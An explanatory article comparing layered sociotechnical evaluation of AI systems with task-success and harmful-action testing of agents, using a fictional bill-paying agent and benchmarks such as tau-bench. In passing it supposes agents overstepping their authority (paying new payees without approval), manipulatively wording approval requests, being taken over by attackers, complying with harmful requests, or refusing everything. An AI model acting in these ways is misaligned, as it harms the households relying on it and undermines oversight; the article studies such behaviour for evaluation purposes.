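# Layered sociotechnical evaluation and task-success testing of AI agents

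## What it means to evaluate an AI agent

Evaluating an AI system means measuring what it does, or what effects it has, and judging the result against some standard. The usual test for the earlier language models behind chatbots consisted of a question, an answer, and a rule for marking the answer. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a payment service, so a test of an agent has to cover its whole course of action and the results. Since late 2023, researchers have proposed two approaches to this. One focuses on whether the agent finishes its tasks and how often it does something harmful along the way. The other also covers the people who use the agent and the society around them.

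### Agents and scaffolds

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives booking a holiday and sending an email on someone's behalf as examples of agent work. It contrasts agents with image classifiers and text-to-image models, whose outputs have no further effect until a person acts on them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It depends on how hard the system's goal is, how complex its environment is, how well it copes with the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no test because it catalogues deployed products. To be included, a system had to do most of a task by itself, chain at least three uses of tools without step-by-step instructions, make changes through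 a computer as well as read from it, and handle loosely worded requests across related tasks. Thirty products met these criteria and further ones on impact and availability.

Suppose a household gives an agent access to its email and bank account and tells it to pay the bills as they fall due. Each morning the agent opens any email that looks like a bill, finds the payee, amount and due date, and schedules a payment. It must ask before paying anyone it has not paid before, or before paying more than $300. The example is fictional, but its parts are ordinary. Staufer and colleagues found four products that stop for the user's approval only at high-risk steps such as payments. Their catalogue would probably exclude the bill-paying agent because it does a single job, even though it moves real money.

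The model inside such an agent only produces text. The scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, turns that text into payments. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it an "agent harness". Xu (2026), in the survey *AI Agent Systems*, describes the work as a loop. With an electricity bill for $140, for example, the agent takes in something from its surroundings (the new email), fetches what it needs from memory (this company bills every month, usually for about $130) and proposes an action (pay $140 on the 14th). A check compares the proposal with the rules before the scaffold passes the payment to the bank, records it in memory and starts again.

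The check might be a few lines of code that block any payment over $300, or just a sentence in the model's instructions. The risk to the household could be quite different in the two cases, even if the model is identical. Anthropic and Xu therefore both advise testing the model and its scaffold together as one system.

### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

A chatbot mostly does harm through its user. If it says a fake invoice is genuine, a person still has to transfer the money and may notice the fraud first. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm directly. The bill-paying agent could send the money before anyone in the household is awake. Testers therefore have to check what the agent changed, not just what it wrote. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, and testers need to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

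Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent often needs to take many correct actions in a row, so errors that are rare at any one step become likely over the whole task. If errors are independent and can't be corrected, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a twenty-step task only about 82% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since agents do sometimes recover from mistakes. The same agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because a model's output varies, so testers repeat each task and report the success rate.

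The developer also does not control the setting. Strangers write most of the emails in the household's inbox. The water company changes the layout of its invoices, a dentist sends a bill as a photograph, and somebody sends a fake reminder with a new account number. Shavit and colleagues call this a long tail of events that are hard to anticipate and compare it with the difficulty that slowed the arrival of self-driving cars.

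Responsibility is also split. They distinguish the model's developer, the deployer who builds a product on it, and the user who sets the goals. For the bill-paying agent, these might be an AI laboratory, a small app company and the household. None of them sees the whole system or runs the bank or the mail service. Staufer and colleagues compared ChatGPT Agent with products from Perplexity and HubSpot and concluded that all three companies had limited control over how their agents interacted with external tools.

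### Four steps, the last of them a judgement

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper, divide a planned evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a target, turns it into a measurable quantity, measures it, and judges the result against a standard. (Open-ended probing, in which testers simply try things to see what happens, follows no such sequence, though it often supplies the target for a later test that does.)

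If the household is worried about fraud, the target is the risk that the agent pays a fake bill. To measure that risk, a tester might build 200 practice inboxes, hide one fake invoice in each, and count how many the agent pays. Suppose it pays six, or 3%. The fourth step is to decide whether 3% is acceptable, which is a value judgement that more measurement cannot settle. One could reasonably compare the agent with a tired parent doing the bills, in which case it might do well, or hold that software with access to a family's savings should meet a much stricter standard than the parent.

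Values also come in before the last step, because choosing how to measure a harm means deciding which part of it counts. The evaluation chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Weidinger, Rauh and eight others, uses misinformation as its example. A tester could count an assistant's false statements, measure how readily people believe them, or track how widely false claims spread as more people use assistants. Similarly, a tester studying fraud against the household could count the fake invoices the agent pays, count the fakes the household approves when the agent asks, or add up the money lost to invoice fraud across every home that uses the product. These measures require quite different studies, and their results may disagree.

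An agent that pays bills can also be wrong in two ways, by paying a fake bill or by holding back a real one. If it holds back every doubtful bill, it will pay no fakes but will let the electricity bill go overdue. Anyone who combines the two errors into one score has to decide how many late bills are worth accepting to prevent one fraud.

Weidinger and colleagues want evaluation thresholds to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. They also expect thresholds to differ between uses, since factual errors matter more in a product that delivers news than in one that helps with creative writing.

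### Testing to improve and testing to assure

A test that helps developers improve a system may be useless for assuring others that the system is safe, and vice versa. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, describe how Google DeepMind kept the two kinds of test separate while building its Gemini models. Development evaluations run repeatedly during the work and show developers what to fix. Assurance evaluations take place at "arm's length" before a release decision, using test prompts that the development team cannot see.

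The reason for the separation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If the makers of the bill-paying agent rerun the same 200 inboxes every week and adjust the agent until it stops paying the fakes, the 3% will fall to zero, but this will mainly show that the agent can handle those 200 fakes. A bank, a regulator or the household needs a result from inboxes that the makers never saw.

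Early tests of a product leave more room to change its design than late tests do, but they reveal less about how people will eventually use it. This tension is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Weidinger and colleagues respond by evaluating at several points during development and continuing to monitor after release.

### Success, harm and the grader

Developers rely mainly on two figures when they test agents. The task success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent reaches the required end state. If the task is to pay a $140 electricity bill by the 14th, and the bank's records show that payment in 92 of 100 runs, the rate is 92%. The harmful-action rate is the share of runs in which the agent does something forbidden, unsafe or outside its authority, such as paying a new payee without asking.

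Neither figure can replace the other, because the same run can count as both a success and a harmful action. For example, the agent might pay a plumber's genuine invoice in the correct amount without first asking the household, even though it had never paid that plumber before. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that in 27% to 78% of reported successes, the agent reached the right end state but violated procedure. The range is wide, and not every violation causes harm, but even 27% is too high to ignore when the procedure exists to protect a bank account.

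A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides which runs count as successes. For the electricity bill, a program that looks up the payment in a mock bank's records is enough. Judging whether the agent explained the payment clearly to the household takes a person, or a language model that applies written criteria and whose verdicts people check from time to time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that "success" combines whether the agent handled the task, whether it kept to the policy, and whether its decision to commit (here, to send the money) was right. A single grader may track one of these well and another badly.

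### Validity

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Weidinger and colleagues, in the 2024 report, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between internal validity, the accuracy of the measurement itself, and external validity, the degree to which the result holds in other settings. The test with 200 inboxes would lack internal validity if every fake invoice misspelled the company's name, because it would then measure how well the agent detects spelling mistakes. It would lack external validity if all the bills came from American utilities and the product was sold in Portugal.

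*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a grader that applies a fixed rule can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. It always gives the same output the same score, and there is no second rater whose disagreement would expose the error.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a case of invalid testing in τ-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers. Some of its airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Similarly, a bill-paying agent that never pays anyone would get full marks on all 200 fake invoices.

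Graders can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor test, τ²-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's view, gave the customer a better result.

Outsiders often learn of test results from a system card, in which a developer reports its tests of a model or product. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate websites, covers breaches of usage policy, false statements and cyber capabilities, among other things. A card for the underlying model is a weaker guide because it leaves out the scaffold. In a catalogue that closed at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of thirty products. A household that wanted to know how often its bill-paying agent breaks the $300 rule would need an agent-specific card.

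### Two approaches

The founding document of the agent-focused approach is OpenAI's white paper of December 2023, by Shavit and colleagues. It recommends that whoever deploys or uses an agent assess whether it does the intended task reliably across the conditions it is likely to meet. If a full assessment is too difficult, they could start with high-risk actions such as financial transactions, and where testing falls short, they may have to rely on safeguards such as human approval. The paper covers failures, in which the agent misses its objective or reaches it in a harmful way, vulnerabilities that let an attacker take over the agent, and abuse by people who mean harm. Anthropic's guide shows the form such testing has since taken, with tasks, repeated trials and graders. In the household example, this approach measures how often the agent handles bills successfully and how often it makes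 forbidden payments. The white paper leaves open how to evaluate the agent and its user together.

Weidinger and colleagues proposed layered evaluation for generative AI in October 2023, and the evaluation chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* applied it to AI assistants in April 2024. The approach is called sociotechnical because it treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. It looks for harm at three layers: the AI system's own capabilities, its interaction with people, and its impact on society. It draws on the principle from safety engineering that context determines whether a capability causes harm. Weidinger and colleagues therefore call tests of the agent alone critical but insufficient. For an agent that handles a household's bills, the other two layers would cover whether the family still reads what it approves after six months of approving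 everything, and how billing and invoice fraud change once millions of homes have given agents access to their inboxes.

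## The case for evaluating at three layers

The claim that testing an agent alone is not enough rests on an argument from system safety, an approach in safety engineering. Weidinger and colleagues apply this argument to AI in their 2023 paper, relying on the engineer Nancy Leveson for the approach.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

By their account, an older approach to safety developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained settings. Engineers worked out how each component or step could fail in isolation, and treated these checks together as a safety evaluation of the whole system. Leveson objects that this approach fails in complex systems, especially where software and people interact with a lot of freedom, because their interactions can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

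Suppose a fraudster emails the household a $180 invoice from an invented gardening firm. The bill-paying agent has never paid the firm, so it asks for approval, as its rules require. A parent who has approved forty genuine requests in a row approves this one too, on the bus. The firm is now a known payee and its invoices are under $300, so the agent pays the next two without asking. Testing the agent against its rules or testing the approval screen would not reveal the fraud, because the agent followed its rules and the screen worked.

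Weidinger and colleagues conclude that a test of an AI system's outputs can only be a proxy for harm, because the harm happens to people and institutions outside the test. They therefore add human interaction and systemic impact layers to the usual capability tests, and each added layer includes more of the context on which harm depends.

The argument shows that checks on the parts can miss harms, but not how often they do. That is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between harms such as invoice fraud and loneliness. Studies of users or of the economy may also miss the same harms as a test of the system, since they have their own weaknesses, which Weidinger and colleagues list method by method.

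### Testing the system itself

At the capability layer, evaluators can examine a model's answers, its training data, the filters around it and the procedures developers use to adapt it to a task. The results serve as early warnings. If a system gives worse answers in Portuguese than in English, Portuguese speakers will probably benefit less from it. The energy it uses per answer is a first hint of its environmental impact.

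In human annotation, people judge a system's outputs against written criteria, such as a content policy. Evaluators generally treat these judgments as the truth and calibrate automated graders against them, so flaws in the judgments carry over to the graders. Raters on crowdsourcing sites tend to be young, educated and white. They earn more by rushing, some use an AI system to do the work, and the material can harm them. When an evaluator merges several raters' judgments into one label, the label leaves out the view of a minority who found the output offensive.

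A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right outcomes. Developers can run one every week at fairly low cost and compare the result with last week's or with another company's system. But a benchmark often covers less than its title suggests. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of harmful stereotypes that included the innocuous word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". Two benchmarks for the same ability can give conflicting results, and correct answers may end up in a model's training data, which lets the model score well from memory. Combining many benchmarks into a suite broadens the coverage, but a single overall score may then hide that the system serves one group badly.

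Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make the system misbehave. Human testers can adapt as they go and so find failures that no fixed list contains. Their findings depend on their imagination, knowledge and skill. Weidinger and colleagues observe that new failures typically appear once the public starts using a system, despite earlier testing.

### Studying the people who use it

At the human interaction layer, evaluators ask whether the system does its job for its users, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether it has side effects, such as overreliance. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation at this layer always requires human participants. Some researchers had begun to use language models in place of participants, but in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues considered the method too immature to support responsible decisions. By that standard, τ-bench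 is a capability test, however lifelike its conversations, because its customers are simulated.

In a behavioural experiment, researchers vary one thing under controlled conditions, such as how confident an assistant sounds, and observe what people do. This suits general-purpose systems because researchers can study a mechanism before anybody has decided on a product. But the more tightly they control the setting, the less it may resemble real use. Samples are often too small to reveal weak effects, and participants tend to come from rich, industrialised democracies. The work is also slow and expensive, and it takes skills in experimental design and ethical review that AI developers may lack.

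User research studies a particular product. Researchers compare two versions of a feature, interview people, ask them to talk aloud as they work, or visit places that have adopted the system, such as hospitals. They can also follow a "user journey", the steps a person takes from a goal to a result, to see where the risk rises. Findings about one product often do not carry over to another. Companies that make AI products often have teams with these skills, but the teams have mostly worked on improving products, and what they learn about risk seldom reaches the public.

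Passive monitoring, the study of usage records without any intervention, comes closest to real life and can run for months. Weidinger and colleagues cite research using records from an online platform, which found that practising the board game Go with an AI teacher affected players' skill and style even after the sessions ended. Without an intervention, though, researchers can rarely isolate what caused a change. Suppose the bill-paying agent's logs show that households approve requests faster in their sixth month than in their first. They may have stopped reading the requests, or they may now recognise their regular payees, and researchers could not tell which from the logs alone.

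### Studying effects at scale

The systemic impact layer covers whatever surrounds the system, whether a single clinic, a national labour market or the river that cools a data centre. Some harms are visible only at this layer. An effect too small to detect in any one user may matter across millions. Other harms have no individual victim, such as a narrower range of ideas when everybody consults the same few systems.

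In a pilot study, a hospital, business or public body adopts the system under close observation. Researchers may watch the work, as ethnographers did in a police force where a non-generative AI system amplified unfair discrimination, or give the system to some organisations and compare them with others that don't have it. The results may not hold elsewhere, or even in the same place once everybody has the system. For example, a company that writes tenders faster with an AI assistant loses its advantage when its rivals buy the same one. A pilot also exposes real people to a system whose effects nobody yet knows.

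Assessors can study a system's impact before release, by working through questions about possible harm, or afterwards, by tracking indicators such as employment, interviewing people who see the effects and collecting reported incidents. Assessment after release captures real effects, but they are hard to separate from other changes over the same period. A policy that changes access to the technology in one place and not another can provide a natural experiment. However, Weidinger and colleagues warn that relying on such policies limits what researchers can study, and that linking the policy, the uptake of the technology and the effect requires strong assumptions. Evidence gathered after release also comes too late to guide the design, and perhaps after people have come to depend on the product.

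Forecasts come earlier. Economists have compared what AI systems can do with the tasks that make up jobs, and evaluators can look at the record of older technologies that resemble the new one. These forecasts depend heavily on how the forecaster defines a capability. Even if an AI system's abilities closely match a bookkeeper's tasks, it is unclear whether the bookkeeper will get more done or lose the job.

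### Layers, not stages

Weidinger and colleagues rank no layer above another, and they reject treating the layers as stages, with tests of the system first, then its users, then society. Evaluators can work at all three layers before a system is finished by examining its training data, studying the psychological mechanisms through which it might do harm, and looking at the economic effects of comparable technologies.

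The boundaries between the layers are gradual. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary for general readers, call them "a matter of degree". Red teaming belongs to the capability layer when testers record what they got the system to do. It belongs partly to the human interaction layer when they record how hard that was, since a malicious user would face the same difficulty. The layers also form feedback loops, because the raters whose judgements shape a model pass on to it the opinions of the society that the model will later affect.

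The 2023 paper's case study shows a limit to working on all layers at once. Systemic harms take time and wide adoption to appear, so evaluators can measure them only after release. Until then, work on that layer consists of forecasts and small-scale trials.

### Misinformation at each layer

In their case study, Weidinger and colleagues break misinformation into narrower concepts, such as whether the system's statements are true, and look for a measure of each.

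At the capability layer, the obvious concept to measure is factual accuracy. Evaluators can check a system's statements against Wikipedia, count the share that identifiable sources support, or run a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods found in human writing. But accuracy is an incomplete guide, because a genuine photograph with a false caption may fool thousands of people, while few will believe a generated video of a cat scuba diving. Weidinger and colleagues therefore add two concepts. One is credibility, which evaluators can approximate with automated scores of how realistic an image looks, although the best known of these scores match human judgement poorly. The other is social relevance, which matters because a fake video of police brutality, for example, can do more damage in the weeks before an election. Journalists and fact-checkers could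 draw up criteria for it.

At the human interaction layer, evaluators can test whether people recognise false or synthetic content, and whether reading it changes their political views or their beliefs about the world. They can also test whether people come to doubt true information. Testing at this layer matters for remedies too, because labelling some content as fake can make unlabelled content look more trustworthy than it is.

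At the systemic impact layer, the concepts to measure are public trust and the amount of synthetic material in circulation. Population-wide surveys can track trust in the news. One study used nationally representative samples of television, desktop and mobile use to estimate how much fake news Americans consumed, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest extending its method to measure the prevalence of AI-generated content. To see whether people were contributing less to shared knowledge, another research team compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with more and less access to an AI system.

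The case study makes it plausible that something can be measured at each layer. But most of its parts come from separate studies of different systems, and some, including much of the work on public trust, concern social media. Weidinger and colleagues do not take one AI system through all three layers, so it is unclear what they would conclude if a system's answers were usually accurate, users readily believed the false ones, and public trust held steady.

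### Assistants that plan and act

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* covers assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, which brings the layered approach closer to evaluating agents. In its evaluation chapter, Weidinger and her co-authors assess how well existing tests cover the concerns raised in the other chapters, including trust, privacy, manipulation, economic impact and users' well-being. Where tests existed, they mostly examined the model and relied on proxies. For example, they measured energy use as a proxy for environmental damage, and a model's tendency to repeat its training data as a proxy for leaks of private information. Testers could check whether an assistant claims to have preferences or a family history, which would be an early sign that users might mistake it for a person.

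Researchers had methods for studying trust and persuasion with real users, but developers did not routinely apply them to assistants. The chapter suggests that companies broaden the role of their user-testing teams, which already have the participants and equipment. Studies of effects on society looked at how coding assistants change work and how automatic suggestions change the way people write to one another.

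Only limited tests, or none, existed for manipulation and for whether a person's relationship with an assistant is appropriate. Weidinger and her co-authors think this is partly because such concepts are hard to turn into something observable. Well-being is hard to observe too. An evaluator could ask people how happy they feel after using an assistant, but would have to ask again months later, because trust and attachment build slowly. More intimate questions would intrude on the privacy that the assistant is also supposed to protect.

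The lack of a test for manipulation is a problem for agents as much as for AI companions. A bill-paying agent that worded its approval requests so that people rarely refused would complete more payments, which would raise its task success rate.

The chapter also warns that evaluators tend to test the use developers intended. But people may grow attached to an assistant meant for office work, or try to enlist it in a crime. Since nobody can test every use of an open-ended product, the chapter recommends mapping out likely uses and beginning with high-risk ones such as medical and legal advice.

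### Who should test what

Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it. Model developers know and control their systems, so they should test capabilities. Companies that build applications can see how people use them, so they should evaluate human interaction. Governments, civic groups and other third parties should lead on systemic impact because they have expertise in fields such as finance or public health, and governments also have a duty to protect the public over the long term. All of them share some responsibility for every layer, and a company that both builds a model and sells products based on it should cover the first two layers.

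The chapter on assistants gives the example of a cloud provider that offers a model to another company for answering students' questions. The provider should test whether the model is adequate for that purpose and for the ways students are likely to use it. The company that adapts the model and offers it to students should then test whether the finished assistant is safe in education.

In the household's case, the AI laboratory would test the model, the app company would study how families approve payments, and a bank regulator or consumer body would look at invoice fraud across the country. The regulator or consumer body would need to know which payments agents had made, and the app company holds much of that information. Weidinger and colleagues partly recognise this problem. They note that application developers are in a key position to study systemic impact because they hold private data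 on use, and that outside testers may need new infrastructure to examine unreleased systems. But they still give public bodies the lead on this layer, and they do not say who would make the companies share their evidence.

Dividing evaluations among different parties can also give each one a reason to stop at its own layer. In their 2024 report on Gemini, Weidinger and colleagues describe focusing on early indicators of harm, such as the model's outputs, and recall their earlier suggestion that different actors run different evaluations. That is reasonable for a model developer as long as somebody else runs the others. But about 86% of the safety evaluations the group had collected by October 2023 were at the capability layer.

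### Limits that the framework's proponents concede

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge how much evaluation will miss, even at three layers. Testers cannot look for failures that nobody has imagined. Some measurements would themselves do harm. To check whether a product works equally well for gay and straight users, an evaluator has to record people's sexual orientation, which could put them at risk. Some communities may also not want the extra scrutiny. Other harms are hard to trace even in hindsight. The paper's example is the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected for years before there was evidence.

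The value judgement behind a measure can also outlast the measure's original purpose, as their survey shows. Of the 83 tests of unfair representation they found, fourteen measured links between gender and occupation, such as a system's tendency to assume that a nurse is a woman. Researchers had built two of the best-known of these tests to check how language software works out whom a pronoun refers to, but developers then adopted them as general measures of bias. The same narrow idea influenced tests of image generators, while bias by age, religion or disability got much less attention.

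The Collingridge dilemma is most severe at the systemic impact layer, where direct evidence of harm comes last. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers can still update software after release, at some cost.

They also describe what they call the realism trade-off. A long study of families using an agent at home would be accurate but slow, and its results would apply mainly to those families. An automated benchmark is quick and general but provides little information about any particular home. They recommend mixing methods, which costs money, and even benchmarks have become expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that a single run of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the others.

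Because of these gaps, the 2023 paper calls for other safeguards alongside evaluation, including public logs of incidents, ways for people who suffer harm to seek redress, and organisations prepared to delay a release or withdraw a product.

### Can the layers handle systems that act?

Weidinger and colleagues wrote the framework for generative AI, which they define as models that take in and produce text, images, audio or video. They sorted existing evaluations by type of output, but an agent's most important output may be an action, such as a bank transfer. Their only comment on wider use is that the framework may also apply to other kinds of AI.

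An agent can do harm with no person in between, which weakens one step of the framework's argument. A test of an agent's actions is therefore a closer proxy for harm than a count of a chatbot's false statements. A test with a mock bank is still a simulation, but the payment it records differs little from the real loss. People who test agents for harmful actions can reasonably reply that their results are more informative than the framework's account of capability tests implies.

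The rest of the argument holds up better. Context still affects how bad a wrong payment is, since a bank may be able to recall it and $180 matters more to some families than to others. The gardening fraud also went through a person, as many consequential actions will as long as agents ask for approval. If anything, the case for studying the agent and its user together is stronger when the user's approval is the main safeguard.

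A more awkward gap is that the human interaction layer centres on users and people exposed to a system's outputs, but an agent's actions also affect people who have never heard of it. Suppose the bill-paying agent delays a plumber's genuine invoice by three weeks. The plumber is not a user, and one late payment is too small to count as a systemic effect. An evaluator could stretch "exposed to outputs" to include him, but nothing in the framework prompts them to.

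The chapter on assistants answers this objection only in part. It covers systems that act, and elsewhere the same volume warns that more autonomy leads to more accidents from misread instructions. Yet the tests surveyed in the evaluation chapter concern what assistants write, how people respond to them, and their wider effects on work and communication. None of them checks whether an assistant took the right action and was authorized to take it. To check that, an evaluator would have to add agent-testing methods to the capability layer, which the framework does not rule out.

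### No thresholds and no rule for combining results

The other objection is that a layered evaluation does not produce an overall verdict. Weidinger and colleagues say that combining results from all three layers gives a comprehensive evaluation of a system's safety, but they do not say how to combine the results or what to do when they conflict.

The omission of thresholds is partly deliberate. A universal pass mark from one company's researchers would defeat their aim of having legitimate processes set the standard for each use. Still, a company with a release date needs some standard in the meantime. In the 2024 report, Weidinger and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind evaluated Gemini Ultra against its own policies on areas such as child safety, hate speech and factual accuracy. The company chose priorities with the help of internal governance bodies and its voluntary commitments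 to the White House. This approach is workable, but it leaves much of the decision with the developer.

Results are sometimes easy to combine. Suppose that in the test with 200 inboxes, the agent pays six fake invoices without asking, blocks 154, and asks the household about the remaining 40. If people approve a quarter of those, ten more payments go out. The total is 16 out of 200, or 8%, compared with 3% for the agent alone. The combined rate is the share of fake invoices that the agent pays without asking, plus the product of the share it asks about and the rate at which people approve those. The approval rate has to come from people who use this agent, because they may trust its requests more, or read them less, than those of another product.

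This works because both layers count fake invoices paid. It would not help an evaluator who had a benchmark score for false statements, an experiment on persuasion and a survey of public trust. Even in the household example, national losses could rise despite a low rate per invoice if fraudsters sent far more fakes once they learned what agents let through. Someone would then have to decide which result mattered more.

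In their 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues propose a different way to connect the layers. Evaluators would keep comparing test results from before release with what happens afterwards, and correct the tests. For example, monitoring might reveal that an AI system writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. Developers could then add a test of whether the code is easy to read. The paper cites a precedent from medicine, where a US database of medical device failures revealed problems that differed by race, and the findings informed guidelines on whom to include in trials.

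For agents, this seems more promising than a fixed formula. The app company could check whether the 8% from its test resembled the rate of fraud in real homes and adjust the test if it did not. But the method needs a history of use, so it helps least with the first release of a new kind of agent. It also depends on finding out about failures, and a household won't report a fake gardening bill it never notices. The 2025 paper suggests starting with high-risk fields, including finance, but it sets no thresholds, gives no rule for weighing conflicting results, and does not discuss agents that act.

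An earlier step is deciding exactly what to measure. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face, and that people with different perspectives should be able to join the debate over what a concept means. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. An evaluator writes a "concept spec", a structured account of a broad idea in measurable terms, with help from an AI system because the work is demanding. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, worked on both papers and on the 2025 paper with Weidinger.

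A shared definition would make the results easier to compare, though it would not determine how much weight each layer deserves. Before measuring overreliance on the bill-paying agent, for example, the laboratory, the app company and a consumer body would have to agree whether a parent who approves a genuine bill without reading it counts as a case.

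## The case for testing tasks and harmful actions

The agent-focused approach relies as much as it can on results that a program can check, such as whether a bank's records show a $140 payment to the electricity company. This lets developers mostly avoid arguments over definitions, such as whether approving an action without reading it counts as overreliance.

### The parts of an agent test

Testers begin with an environment, which is a copy of the agent's workplace. For the bill-paying agent, it might consist of a mock inbox and a mock bank. For agents that operate whole computers, the OSWorld benchmark provides an operating system and uses scripts to inspect the files, settings and databases that the agent leaves behind. The testers then write a task, decide which tools the agent may use, and record the end state that will count as success. After each run, a grader compares the actual end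 state with the recorded one, and the testers reset the environment and repeat the task.

τ-bench, the customer-service test that an idle agent could partly pass, has all of these parts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built one environment for an online shop and another for an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools for looking up or changing records. In one of its 115 tasks, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent cannot see these instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

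The grader gives two marks, each 0 or 1, and multiplies them. The agent earns one mark if the final database matches the expected one exactly, which here means that it has returned the bottle to Mei's credit card and changed nothing else. It earns the other if it has told her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The conversation can take any course as long as it leads there. To make this simple grader fair, Yao and colleagues had to write instructions that allow only one correct outcome. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with an older model to find ambiguous wording. In return they got a cheap test, at about 61 cents per conversation, including 23 cents for the simulated customer. (How well simulated customers stand in for real ones is a separate question.)

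*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a later extension, is closer to the household's situation. It simulates customer support at a financial company, with 97 tasks and 698 internal documents. The agent has to read about some of its tools in those documents before it can use them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the company's rules require the agent to cancel it. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks worked through a solution to each one. The best combination of model and search method succeeded in 25.52% of single attempts. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the documents they needed, the best model still succeeded in only 39.69% of attempts. The agents therefore struggled to apply the rules as well as to find them.

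### Success once and success every time

The usual success rate is an average over tasks:

success rate = (1/T) × Σ (c/n)

Here T is the number of tasks, n is the number of runs of each task, and c is the number of those runs that succeed. Yao and colleagues added a stricter measure, called pass^k, which is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ [C(c, k) / C(n, k)]

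C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random all succeeded. Suppose the agent pays the electricity bill correctly in six of eight runs. The eight runs form 28 pairs, and both runs succeeded in 15 of them, so pass^2 for this task is 15/28, or about 54%.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs of a task has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). At the same success rate, an agent handling a household's monthly water bill would have a 28% chance of going a full year without a mistake.

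The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. This agent is much easier for the household to work with, because they can learn which bill to pay by hand. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In the shop, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it handled some tasks almost every time, but these made up at most a quarter of the set.

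Anthropic contrasts pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, with pass@k, the chance that at least one does. A programmer who can check the results may need only one good solution out of ten. An agent that pays a household's bills has to get each payment right, because the household can't make several payments and then choose the correct one.

Newer models succeed much more often than GPT-4o, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that reliability had improved much less. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in τ-bench's airline set and in GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing the web and handling files. They removed deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it. For each task they computed consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded.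 An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Consistency stayed low across the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, as when a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Many models then did worse, though most coped well when the testers made tools fail at random. Their overall reliability score, which also covers how well an agent predicts its own success, rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and barely on GAIA. The score depends on their choice of components and weights, and on the single scaffold they used for each benchmark. Even so, five runs per task cost little, and a developer who reports only an average leaves out information a customer would want.

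### Four kinds of harmful action

"Harmful action" covers several kinds of event, and testers measure them separately because the cause differs.

Users sometimes ask for harmful things, so testers make such requests themselves and count how often the agent complies. For the bill-paying agent, they might ask it to send a fake invoice to everybody in the address book. Rabanser and colleagues note that safety evaluation in machine learning has concentrated on requests of this kind, and cite AgentHarm, a benchmark built for the purpose. An agent that agrees to send the invoices but cannot work out how to attach them has complied without doing harm, so testers learn more if they record willingness and ability separately. They also need similar but harmless requests, such as sending a genuine invoice to a list of customers, to catch an agent that refuses everything.

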